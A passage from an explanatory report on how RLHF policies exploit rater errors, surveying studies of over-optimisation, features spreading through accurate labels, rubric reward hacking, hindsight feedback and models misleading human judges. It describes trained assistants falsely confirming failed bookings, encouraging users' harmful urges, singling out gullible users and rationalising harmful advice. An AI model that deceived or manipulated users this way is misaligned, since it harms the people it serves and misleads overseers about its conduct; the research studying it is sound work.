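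In the first round, the gold score eventually collapsed. Once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200, the score fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even that far out, whichever way the researchers had combined the comparisons. (Zero has no special meaning on this scale, but the labeller never changed, so scores from different rounds are comparable.)

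The gap between the learned score and the gold score narrowed from round to round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of learned scores with that of gold scores, after putting both on the same scale. In each of the four rounds, the two distributions drew closer at first, then moved apart again as the policy drifted beyond the answers in the training data. This happened fastest in the first round. Heavy optimisation pushes a policy towards the highest-scoring answers, so errors in those scores matter more than the average suggests.

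The researchers varied three things between rounds:

| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Keeping everything worked best, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |
| Reward models | Latest only, average score, lowest score, or averaged weights | Little difference between the latest model, the average score and averaged weights at 70 million parameters |
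| Starting policy | Original, latest, or a blend of the last round's starting and finished policies | The original was the most reliable |

When all comparisons are kept, the fourth reward model trains on about 4,000 of them and the first on only 1,000, so some of the fourth model's advantage comes from having more data. But fresh labels also helped when the amount of data stayed the same. A fourth-round reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons avoided the first round's collapse, although this setup was run only four times.

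Larger reward models, with 160 million parameters, did better throughout. They helped most when the researchers combined the scores of models from different rounds, which by the fourth round worked nearly as well as pooling the data. Even the larger models had only about a fortieth of the labeller's parameters, so their small size may cause some of the remaining error. A developer whose reward model is closer in capacity to the process it imitates might see less of this error.

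### Policies that do not recover

The policies that continued from the previous round's finished policy over-optimised in the first and second rounds, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that used the same sampling of old and new comparisons but restarted from the original model improved with every round, so the labels did not cause the poor results.

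Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to prolonged optimisation, which had narrowed the range of answers the policy produced. A policy can learn only from answers it still produces. The invented example had the same problem when its raters learned nothing for ten rounds. Blending the last round's starting and finished policies gave steady improvement on average, but did not fix the runs that had over-optimised most.

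Even a completely accurate correction can therefore arrive too late. Restarting from the original model, as Bai and colleagues did in their weekly updates, avoids this, but it discards the previous round's optimisation and limits how far the policy can improve. When raters make mistakes, restarting should also keep those mistakes from compounding, as a fixed reference policy did in the invented example.

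The results are more encouraging than Gauthier and colleagues' theory of alignment collapse, in which a policy can keep moving to newly overrated answers. But they don't guarantee that more rounds would solve the problem completely. Wolf and colleagues relate the process to a theory of predictions that change what they predict. In that theory, a reward model is stable if optimising a policy against it and retraining it on the resulting answers produces the same reward model. Steady convergence to such a model requires, among other conditions, that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. PPO can turn small changes in reward into large changes in behaviour, so this condition generally fails. Even a stable reward model could be a bad one, because it could have settled on the raters' mistakes.

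### Good answers with an unwanted feature

Accurate labels can also spread a feature that raters don't want. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment with the word "AI", the rater slightly disliked the word, but the policy had learned to use it in its better answers.

The researchers built this link on purpose. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, to use the word "AI" mainly when a prompt contained the phrase "can you". They then fine-tuned it on two sets of answers to prompts containing that phrase, both written by GPT-4.1-mini. One set was accurate and safe, and used "AI" in every sentence after the first. The other did not use the word and told the user to do something harmful without any warning. After both stages, the model used "AI" in 42.4% of its answers to prompts containing "can you" and 11.8% of its answers to other prompts.

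GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst formed a training pair. To check that its rankings weren't peculiar to GPT-4.1, Hahm and colleagues asked 20 people to choose the best and worst answers to 50 prompts each.

| Which answer contains "AI" | Pairs ranked by GPT-4.1 | Pairs chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred one | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| Only the rejected one | 0.12% | 1.31% |
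| Both | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 58.41% |

When only one answer had the word, GPT-4.1 preferred that answer 99.7% of the time and people preferred it 96.5% of the time. They were probably right, because good advice that mentions AI too often is better than an instruction to do something dangerous.

Training on these preferences with either PPO or DPO raised the share of answers containing the word from 19.4% to 100%. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers, without training the policy further, raised it from 20% to 60%. GPT-4.1 also judged the answers better than the starting policy's, so the developer would have seen real improvement along with the increased use of the word.

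Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine features more harmful than the word "AI". Three policies promoted a brand (Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike), three produced propaganda, such as claims that one sex is superior, and three pursued goals such as their own continued operation. In each case, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made the feature more common.

### How the word spread

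The reward model had learned to score answers containing the word higher than otherwise similar answers without it. This was not the only reason the word spread, because it also spread under reward models that penalised it.

Hahm and colleagues tested four publicly available reward models that had not been trained on the policy's answers. On pairs of similar answers, each usually scored the one without the word "AI" higher. One, Skywork-Reward, gave an average of 3.2 to answers with the word and 7.7 to those without. But on the policy's own answers, its averages were −6.3 with the word and −37.4 without. Selecting high-scoring answers still favoured those with the word, because most of the bad answers did not contain it.

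The covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues predicts this, since it does not depend on why answers with a trait score higher. A perfect measure of quality would have had much the same effect on this policy, because it would have penalized the needless word far less than the dangerous advice.

To isolate the reward model's contribution, the researchers used its training data on two models that had not learned to link the word with quality. PPO raised the share of answers containing the word from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B, measured at the point in training where each did best against its starting version. So the reward model's preference for the word can make an ordinary policy use it more, but the increase was much smaller than in the main experiment. The models and training runs also differed in other ways, so the comparison gives only a rough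 idea of how much each cause contributed.

The size of the quality gap also mattered. In one version of the experiment, the answers with the word were only slightly better than the others, and choosing the best of 16 raised the word's share from 11.0% to 33.2%. In another, the two kinds of answer were about equally good, and the share did not rise. In that version, when only one answer in a pair had the word, GPT-4.1 more often preferred the one without it (9.21% of all pairs, against 5.74%).

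Real models may well link good answers with unwanted features, but these experiments don't measure how often. Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately trained the link in and that it is an open question whether it arises in ordinary training. The main version is especially artificial, since a model that alternates between helpful advice and dangerous orders would normally have other problems that a developer would notice first.

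### What a comparison leaves out

A rater who prefers one answer to another does not record why. If the preferred answer is both more accurate and full of references to AI, the label is consistent with a preference for accuracy, for references to AI, or for both. The label is ambiguous even though the rater made no mistake.

A small invented case shows what further labels could and couldn't settle. Suppose the score of an answer is

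$$r = a q + b w$$

where q is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and w is 1 if the answer contains the word. Raters care about quality, with a = 3, and mildly dislike the word, with b = −0.5.

If every pair compares a good answer that contains the word with a bad answer that doesn't, the difference in score is always a + b, or 2.5, and raters choose the good answer about 92% of the time. These labels determine the sum but not a or b separately. A reward model with a = 1.25 and b = 1.25 fits them exactly as well as the true values do, although it rewards the word as much as quality.

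If training has put the word into every answer, new pairs differ only in quality, so they show that a is 3 but provide no information about b. A reward model trained only on these pairs could still score answers higher for containing the word, and if the developers restarted from the original policy, the word could spread again.

Pooling old and new labels would solve this particular problem. The old ones give a + b = 2.5 and the new ones give a = 3, so b must be −0.5. But that calculation depends on the difference between raters choosing the better answer 92% of the time and 95% of the time, and it assumes that quality is a single quantity with the same meaning in both sets of pairs. When preferences are as one-sided as those in Hahm and colleagues' data, the labels show which answer won but give little information about how large the gap was.

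### Fresh labels and other remedies

Hahm and colleagues did pool the labels when they tried iterated RLHF. In each new round, they took the previous round's best policy, had GPT-4.1 rank its answers to 2,560 new prompts and added the resulting pairs to the old ones. They then restarted training from the original policy. Use of the word spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

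The makeup of the data suggests why the correction took so long. By the fifth round, both answers contained the word in 64.52% of all pairs, up from 3.12% at the start. The published shares imply that about 95% of the newly added pairs had the word in both answers. Almost none of the new pairs had an answer without the word beating one with it, so the new labels diluted the link between the word and quality but rarely contradicted it.

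That leaves some doubt about whether the fifth reward model learned that the word was undesirable. The original policy still linked the word with quality, so a reward model that improved quality less would also have spread the word less. Hahm and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between removing the bias and improving the answers.

Three kinds of reward model designed to resist being gamed showed a similar trade-off. With two of them, InfoRM and RRM, the word appeared in at most 59% and 67% of answers, respectively, but the trained policies beat the starting policy only 64% and 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. The third, WARM, averages the weights of several reward models. Its policy won more than 90% of the time but used the word in every answer.

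A developer could resolve the ambiguity more directly by taking a good answer, removing only the references to AI and asking raters to compare the two versions. In the invented case, about 62% would choose the version without the word, and a few hundred such comparisons would be enough to reveal the dislike. The policy rarely produces such pairs by itself, so the developer or another model would have to write them. The policy might also need examples of good answers without the word, since no reward model can reinforce answers that never appear.

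The same test distinguishes ambiguity from rater error. If raters prefer the version without the feature, their preferences did not cause the feature to spread, and adding their choices to the training data gives the reward model information it lacked. If they prefer the version with the feature even though it makes the answer no better, they are mistaken, and training on their choices will reproduce the mistake in the reward model.

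The developer has to suspect a feature before testing it. Hahm and colleagues tried to find suspicious prompts automatically. They sampled 512 answers to each prompt and checked whether the answers fell into two distinct groups, one scoring higher than the other. This method flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the policy they had tampered with and two for an ordinary model. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", which they had planted, but more than half of those prompts did not contain it.

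## Experiments with simulated raters who can be fooled

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat assistants on the reactions of simulated users designed to reward certain kinds of bad answer. They used no learned reward model, so the assistants could exploit only the users' mistakes.

### Learning from thumbs, round after round

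A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer rather than comparing two, so Williams and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains a policy directly on single answers labelled good or bad.

In each iteration, the latest policy held 160 conversations per environment with simulated users. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They then trained the policy on these examples with one pass of KTO to produce the policy for the next iteration. They repeated this until satisfaction levelled off, then evaluated the version with the highest satisfaction, since a developer would probably choose it too.

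The ratings came from another language model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which read the conversation and predicted how the user would rate the latest answer from 1 to 10. The researchers had first asked for an occasional thumbs up or thumbs down, but language models were very bad at following that instruction.

Training on only the highest- and lowest-rated conversations quickly makes rare behaviour common. If the assistant does something in five of 160 conversations, or about 3%, and those five get the highest ratings, they make up half of the ten positive examples. This may be why a few iterations were enough to change the starting policy, even though Meta had trained it to be safe and KTO finds new behaviour only by chance.

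### What the assistants learned

The experiments covered four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that the assistant could get a good rating by behaving harmfully.

| Setting | Situation | What earns a high rating | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user describes an urge, such as gambling or theft | Support for acting on it | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
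| Booking | The user wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about an error | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on actions | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A conversation after a choice the user enjoyed | To play down the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | The user's question reveals their views | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

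Before training, the assistant behaved acceptably in almost all of these conversations. The exceptions were some of its advice on actions and its answers about politics, where it already tended to agree with the user. After training, the measured harm in the most dangerous therapy topics reached 100%, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asks whether she may sell medicine from her workplace and replace it after she wins. The trained assistant calls this a clever plan and advises her to watch the inventory closely.

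The behaviour became more extreme over successive iterations. Fresh feedback never corrected it, because the simulated users had fixed standards and could not learn from earlier rounds. The experiment therefore shows what happens when raters never realise they are being fooled, but not whether real users would realise it.

Williams and colleagues found the same pattern with three Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

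### The booking that never happened

In the booking conversations, a user might ask for three tickets to a Broadway show. The assistant calls a booking tool, which returns an error every time. The user sees the assistant's messages but not the tool's response, much like the rater in Lang and colleagues' example of a hidden error message.

If the assistant admits that the booking failed, the user is disappointed and gives a low rating. If it says that the tickets are booked, the user is pleased and can't tell that the claim is false, so training rewards the lie (a case of deceptive inflation). A real customer would find out at the theatre, but by then the rating would already be in the training data.

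The assistant also learned two subtler ways to avoid mentioning the error. It could question whether the user should make the booking at all, for example by bringing up the weather in New York, or it could act as if it had not yet tried to book and ask for more details.

The researchers made concealment fairly easy. They instructed the assistant to handle errors gracefully and told it that the user would not know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it. They also told the simulated user that it doesn't like errors. But the assistant behaved acceptably with the same instructions before training, so the change came from the feedback.

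### When only a few users can be fooled

Not everyone who asks for help with a gambling habit will reward an assistant for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Gameable users wanted the assistant to approve of their harmful behaviour, and the others wanted to be talked out of it. Notes at the start of each conversation generally described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the assistant, and the others as people who made their own decisions.

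Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to recognise them from the notes and encourage their harmful urges, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that this targeting weakened as the gameable share fell.

The notes matter because, if they reliably identify the gameable users, the assistant can raise its average rating by encouraging only those users. Encouraging everyone would have been a poor strategy, since it would raise the average only if the gain from each gameable user were more than 49 times the loss from each of the others.

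The assistant can learn to target gameable users from a clue unrelated to vulnerability. In a version where half the users were gameable, the notes for gameable users mentioned red objects and the notes for the others mentioned blue ones. The assistant learned to target the gameable users even faster than when the notes described them as gullible, possibly because a safety-trained model is more careful with people it knows to be gullible. When the two groups had identical openings, the assistant had to work out the difference during the conversation and did so less reliably. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

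An outside check is harder when only a few users receive harmful answers. In the invented example, checking 100 random answers revealed the problem. If only 2% of users receive harmful answers, 100 random conversations will include two of those users on average, with a 13% chance of including none. A developer would do better to sort conversations by what the assistant knows about the user and check each group separately, but may not know which details matter.

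Paid annotators are harder to target in this way, because the policy usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can exploit only the errors that annotators share. Williams and colleagues mention an exception for annotators who chat with the model themselves, as Bai and colleagues' annotators did.

### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every iteration, using public datasets of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. Even when this data made up 75% of the training examples, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

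The second was to use GPT-4o-mini to check each conversation before training and remove any it classified as harmful. The researchers tried four versions, including one with a long list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best, and much of the harmful behaviour remained.

In the therapy and political conversations, the GPT-4o-mini filter removed most of the openly harmful examples. The assistant learned from the remaining borderline examples and still produced answers that the filter would have rejected. In the booking and action-advice conversations, the filter missed much of the subtler manipulation.

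The booking results show that a filter can change which mistake the policy exploits. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter, GPT-4o-mini, could see the tool's error messages, and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception, but it still did not remove these conversations.

Suppose, for example, that users rate an honest report of the error 3, a false confirmation 9, and a plausible reason for not making the trip 6. A perfect filter for false confirmations would remove the users' largest error. But discouraging the trip would still score three points more than honesty, so training would push the policy toward discouraging it.

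Standard safety tests didn't reliably reveal these problems. The researchers gave the trained models two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a test of toxic language. Scores often did not change, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the starting model. The models with added safety data scored better than before but were still harmful in therapy conversations.

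The harmful behaviour extended beyond the exact situations used in training. For example, the model trained on advice about actions also lied about bookings. But the standard tests use tasks like giving feedback on a poem or answering a quiz question, and contain nothing like the notes on a vulnerable user. Williams and colleagues recommend looking at outputs from the conversations used in training, which only the developer can do.

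They also asked a trained model to write private reasoning before each answer, which it had not done during training. The model almost always explained its harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine, yet only one of 20 sampled answers advised him not to take it. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", but caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answers. A developer who relied on the model's explanations would often find apparently good intentions.

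### How much the simulator assumed

The researchers wrote the vulnerabilities into the simulated raters. In therapy talk, for instance, the rating model's instructions said that a user with a spending problem would like the chatbot to approve of their overspending. These experiments therefore provide no evidence about whether, or how often, real users reward such answers.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. They are most direct about the advice on actions, where users who make the harmful choice then have a good experience and rate the assistant well. They also note that a real booking tool would not fail every time.

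They reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how common it is. Because targeting worked with 2% of users, they argue that the result matters even if only a small minority rates answers this way. They did not run the experiment on real people because it would have been expensive and, for these topics, probably unethical. They cite Wen and colleagues' study with human evaluators as supporting evidence from lower-stakes tasks.

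The 2% result is a good answer to the complaint that most people aren't so easily led, but a weaker answer to doubts about the feedback signal. The simulated users gave a finely graded rating to every conversation, whereas Han and colleagues received a heart on only about one message in a thousand. If 2% of users were gameable and left hearts as often as everyone else, only one message in 50,000 would carry a heart from a gameable user. A service handling 100 million messages a day would still collect 2,000 such hearts a day, but they would be much noisier than the simulator's ratings.

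Real reactions can reward the wrong things. In Han and colleagues' live tests, the most aggressive training on hearts raised the share of turns with a stylised "Bye!" from 0.7% to 2.8%. Nie and colleagues decided against using predicted thumbs-up ratings directly in reinforcement learning, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. These problems are much milder than those in the simulations.

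The experiments are also limited by their models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma 2, which date from 2024 and are far less capable than the assistants people use now. A newer model might be better at resisting harmful feedback or better at exploiting it. Williams and colleagues expect more powerful training methods to make manipulation more effective, but they could not test this because training over conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable.

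A later study, *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), used a somewhat newer but also small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It applied a single round of KTO with varying proportions of biased simulated users. When nearly 40% of users were biased, the model's honesty score on a general test of deception fell substantially. That is a much larger share than 2%, but the studies measured different things. A general test averages over many situations, so it can miss behaviour that the model shows only with a few users.

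### AI raters of different accuracy

The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study were either gameable or not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI studied what happens as a rater becomes more accurate. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained the same model with a weaker and a stronger AI rater on medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. The AI rater decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the training reward was the weighted share of criteria it judged to be met. This study did not use a learned reward model either.

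A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided the outside check. It applied the same rubrics, but the researchers did not train on its judgements. Before training, they compared candidate raters with the panel's majority vote on answers from the starting policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They chose GPT-4o-mini as the weaker rater and GPT-OSS-120B, which costs more to run, as the stronger one.

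| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly credited, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Criteria wrongly credited, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate in training, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate in training, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

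(The shares of wrongly credited criteria are out of all judgements, so they are lower than false positive rates, which count only the criteria that an answer failed.)

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 questions every 25 training steps and identified the criteria that the rater had started to credit since the previous test. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected. A rate of 65% therefore means that about two-thirds of the policy's latest apparent gains were false.

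The share of new credits that are false can rise because false credits increase or because genuine ones decrease. Suppose that 39 of the first 100 new credits are false. If the number of false credits stays at 39 while genuine ones drop from 61 to 21, the rate rises to 65%, although the policy isn't exploiting the rater any more than before. Some of the increase may therefore reflect the policy running out of real improvements. But Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of false credits also grew. With the weaker rater, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off.

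HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by doctors, showed the same split. The medical policy trained with the weaker rater reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the stronger rater improved until the end.

Both raters wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. Each kind of mistake accounted for roughly a third of the false credits, and the proportions hardly changed during training or between raters. The stronger rater made fewer of these mistakes but still made all three kinds.

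The reduction was larger than the initial comparison suggested. On the starting policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini had given wrongful credit about two to four times as often as GPT-OSS-120B. During training, it gave about seven times as much. The two comparisons aren't quite equivalent, since the first used the panel's majority and the second required all three members to reject a criterion. Still, training would plausibly widen the difference, because it moves the policy towards answers that its own rater overrates. A developer who chooses a cheap rater because it performs almost as well on ordinary answers may underestimate how much wrongful credit it will give during training.

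Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to detect the problem without a panel. They have the policy answer with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to give the same answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. This measure followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped improving partway through training with the weaker rater. It takes little compute and looks useful for deciding when to stop training, but it depends on the rubric having the right criteria.

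### An accurate rater with an incomplete rubric

Even with the stronger rater, the medical policy's answers got worse in ways that the rubrics barely covered. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy to the starting one on 85.8% of prompts when it judged answers by the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when it compared the answers without a rubric.

The judges without a rubric rated answers on seven-point scales. Completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers became much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

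The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

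Even perfect use of such a rubric would therefore leave some rater error. A more accurate rater reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

All of these figures depend on AI judges. Each panel member agreed with human experts about as well as experts typically agree with one another, but the panel could still miss the same errors as the raters it was checking. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results vary between training runs. They did repeat the medical experiment with the weaker rater on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate rose by about the same amount.

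### Rating the advice after seeing the outcome

Another way to reduce rater error is to give the same rater better evidence. When someone rates a chatbot's advice immediately, the rating depends on how they expect the advice to turn out, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters the consequences before they rate. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so a language model simulates them.

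In their main experiment, a chatbot advises customers of an online shop. It can see the features of three products, but the customer can't. The customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and prefers the cheapest product that meets it. Llama-3.1-70B plays the customer, who talks to the chatbots of two shops, decides what to buy and says which shop gave better service. The customer judges the service either right after deciding (immediate feedback) or after learning whether the chosen product meets the requirement (hindsight feedback).

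The researchers scored each customer's outcome. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scores 1. They collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and trained chatbots with PPO or DPO.

With immediate feedback and PPO, a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average score was −0.71. At least 71% of the customers must have bought something unsuitable and would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. With hindsight feedback, the customers' average score was 0.18.

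DPO with immediate feedback did less damage than PPO, with an average score of −0.51. PPO samples new answers from the current policy as it trains, so it may find more ways to please the customer. Neither method collected fresh ratings during training, so the difference is not evidence about repeated rounds of feedback.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each try one of two chatbots, which they had trained from Llama-3-8B with DPO. Participants chose from a few set questions to ask the chatbot and decided whether to buy a product. They rated the service immediately, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

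| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, though one gave much worse advice. This is direct evidence that real people can miss a large difference in quality when they give ratings immediately. The study was small, and the stakes were low because participants received $1.10 and didn't spend their own money. Training relied entirely on the simulated customer and didn't use the participants' ratings.

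To check the simulation, Liang and colleagues showed ten of the training scenarios to 30 people each. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the human majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few for much confidence, because a simulation that agreed with the majority only three times out of four would still match all ten about 6% of the time. Comparing the simulation with the majority also hides individual differences, including any small group of customers who would be easy to exploit.

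### What hindsight depends on

Hindsight training depends on the quality of the simulated outcomes, but Liang and colleagues argue that these don't have to be very accurate, provided that the simulator can't see what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot then gains nothing by making the outcome sound better than it is. When they replaced Llama-3.1-70B with the much weaker Llama-2-7B as the simulator, the average PPO score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

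That result is encouraging, but the simulator's task was easy. Whether a television has 8K resolution can be looked up, while judging advice about an illness or an investment would require predicting the outcome. Independence also protects against only one kind of exploitation. The chatbot can't cause the simulator to make a false prediction, but it can still learn to recommend whatever the simulator wrongly predicts will turn out well. Armstrong and colleagues' uninfluenceable process has the same limit.

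Raters who see the outcome can still miss something that matters. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two suitable models cost $770 and $950, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, found that it had adjustable racks and had no reason to complain, although the purchase scores 0.81 instead of 1 by Liang and colleagues' measure. The chatbot had said nothing false, so the customer would have had to know about the cheaper model to give a lower rating. When Liang and colleagues tested a version in which customers learned about all the products, satisfaction and the customers' actual scores were closer together.

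### Whether exploitation falls with rater error

Mahmoud and colleagues varied the rater and Liang and colleagues varied the evidence, each holding the other factor fixed. Exploitation fell in both cases, which is encouraging for anyone planning to pay for better raters, longer checks or critiques written by another model. In the rubric experiment, exploitation fell by more than the raters' accuracy on ordinary answers would have predicted.

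Williams and colleagues' booking filter is the main reason not to expect exploitation to decline steadily as raters improve. The filter removed the most serious error, and the policy switched to another. A rater's average accuracy can improve a great deal without affecting the highest-scoring bad answer the policy can produce. If that answer still scores better than an honest one, training still pushes the policy towards it. The dishwasher case is milder, because the remaining error cost the customer $180 instead of leaving them with an appliance they couldn't use.

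None of these experiments fully shows how exploitation changes as a rater's errors shrink. Mahmoud and colleagues compared two raters that differed in many ways besides accuracy, with one run each. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* comes closer by varying the proportion of biased users, but it uses only one round of training. A better test would give one simulated rater a known error and reduce it in small steps, repeating the training several times at each step. Each training run would have several rounds, with new ratings in every round. The rater would also need to be able to change its standards after seeing bad answers.

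## The human-judge experiment on misleading answers, and the attempt to reproduce it

Simulated raters have only the weaknesses their designers give them. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wen and colleagues measured what real people accept. They trained language models with RLHF, then had people judge answers from before and after training. Approval rose, correctness hardly changed, and people accepted many more wrong answers. Another group has since found serious flaws in how the models were trained, and the two groups disagree about how much the flaws matter.

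The paper calls the effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for unintended. Earlier researchers had mostly made models misleading on purpose, for example by prompting them to deceive or training them on rewards designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether RLHF would produce the same behaviour under what they call "standard, innocuous practices". Most of the later dispute is about whether their practices fit that description.

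### Two tasks and three training rewards

The first task, QuALITY, tests reading comprehension on passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the correct answers. Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, so guessing would be right half the time. The model had to choose an option and argue for it.

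The second task, APPS, consists of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

For QuALITY, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 531 answers with arguments from an earlier study. For APPS, they fine-tuned Deepseek-Coder-7B on 2,148 problems with correct solutions. They then trained these models with PPO against three different rewards:

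| Task | Training reward | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | A reward model that predicts whether people accept an argued answer | 8,525 human verdicts from an earlier study of debate, with no time limit |
| QuALITY, general | A reward model that predicts which of two answers people prefer | 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena |
| APPS | 1 if the program passes the two easiest tests, otherwise 0 | A pilot in which people checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average |

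The APPS reward used no human labels, because there were too few to train a reward model. It still approximated the verdicts of the people who later judged the programs reasonably well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between people's verdicts and true correctness (0.49).

### What people accepted

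For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues selected 35 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For APPS, they selected ten students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. They had started with 45 people for QuALITY and 20 for APPS, and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, for instance by agreeing with whatever the model argued.

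QuALITY evaluators had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Reading a 5,000-token passage normally takes about 15 minutes, so they could only search for relevant parts. APPS evaluators had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Neither group knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. On QuALITY, a correct verdict paid $3 and any other paid $1.50. On APPS, a verdict given with full confidence paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, one given with 75% confidence paid $4 or $2, and "unsure" paid $2. An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked would therefore earn $5 on average by giving a verdict with full confidence, but only $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities. They counted any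 confidence above 50% as approval.

The researchers used 250 questions for each comparison. On 200 of them, the two versions of the model were either both right or both wrong, with about half the questions in each group. On the other 50, only one version was right. The researchers reweighted the results to match the full mix of questions, but they calculated the false positive rate only from the questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 per comparison.

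| | QuALITY, task-specific | QuALITY, general | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |
| p-value for the increase in errors | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The false positive rates for QuALITY isolate the effect of the model's arguments unusually well. Each question has only two options, so on the questions these rates cover, the model must have chosen the same wrong option before and after training. People accepted that option about 24 percentage points more often after training, so the increase must come from the arguments.

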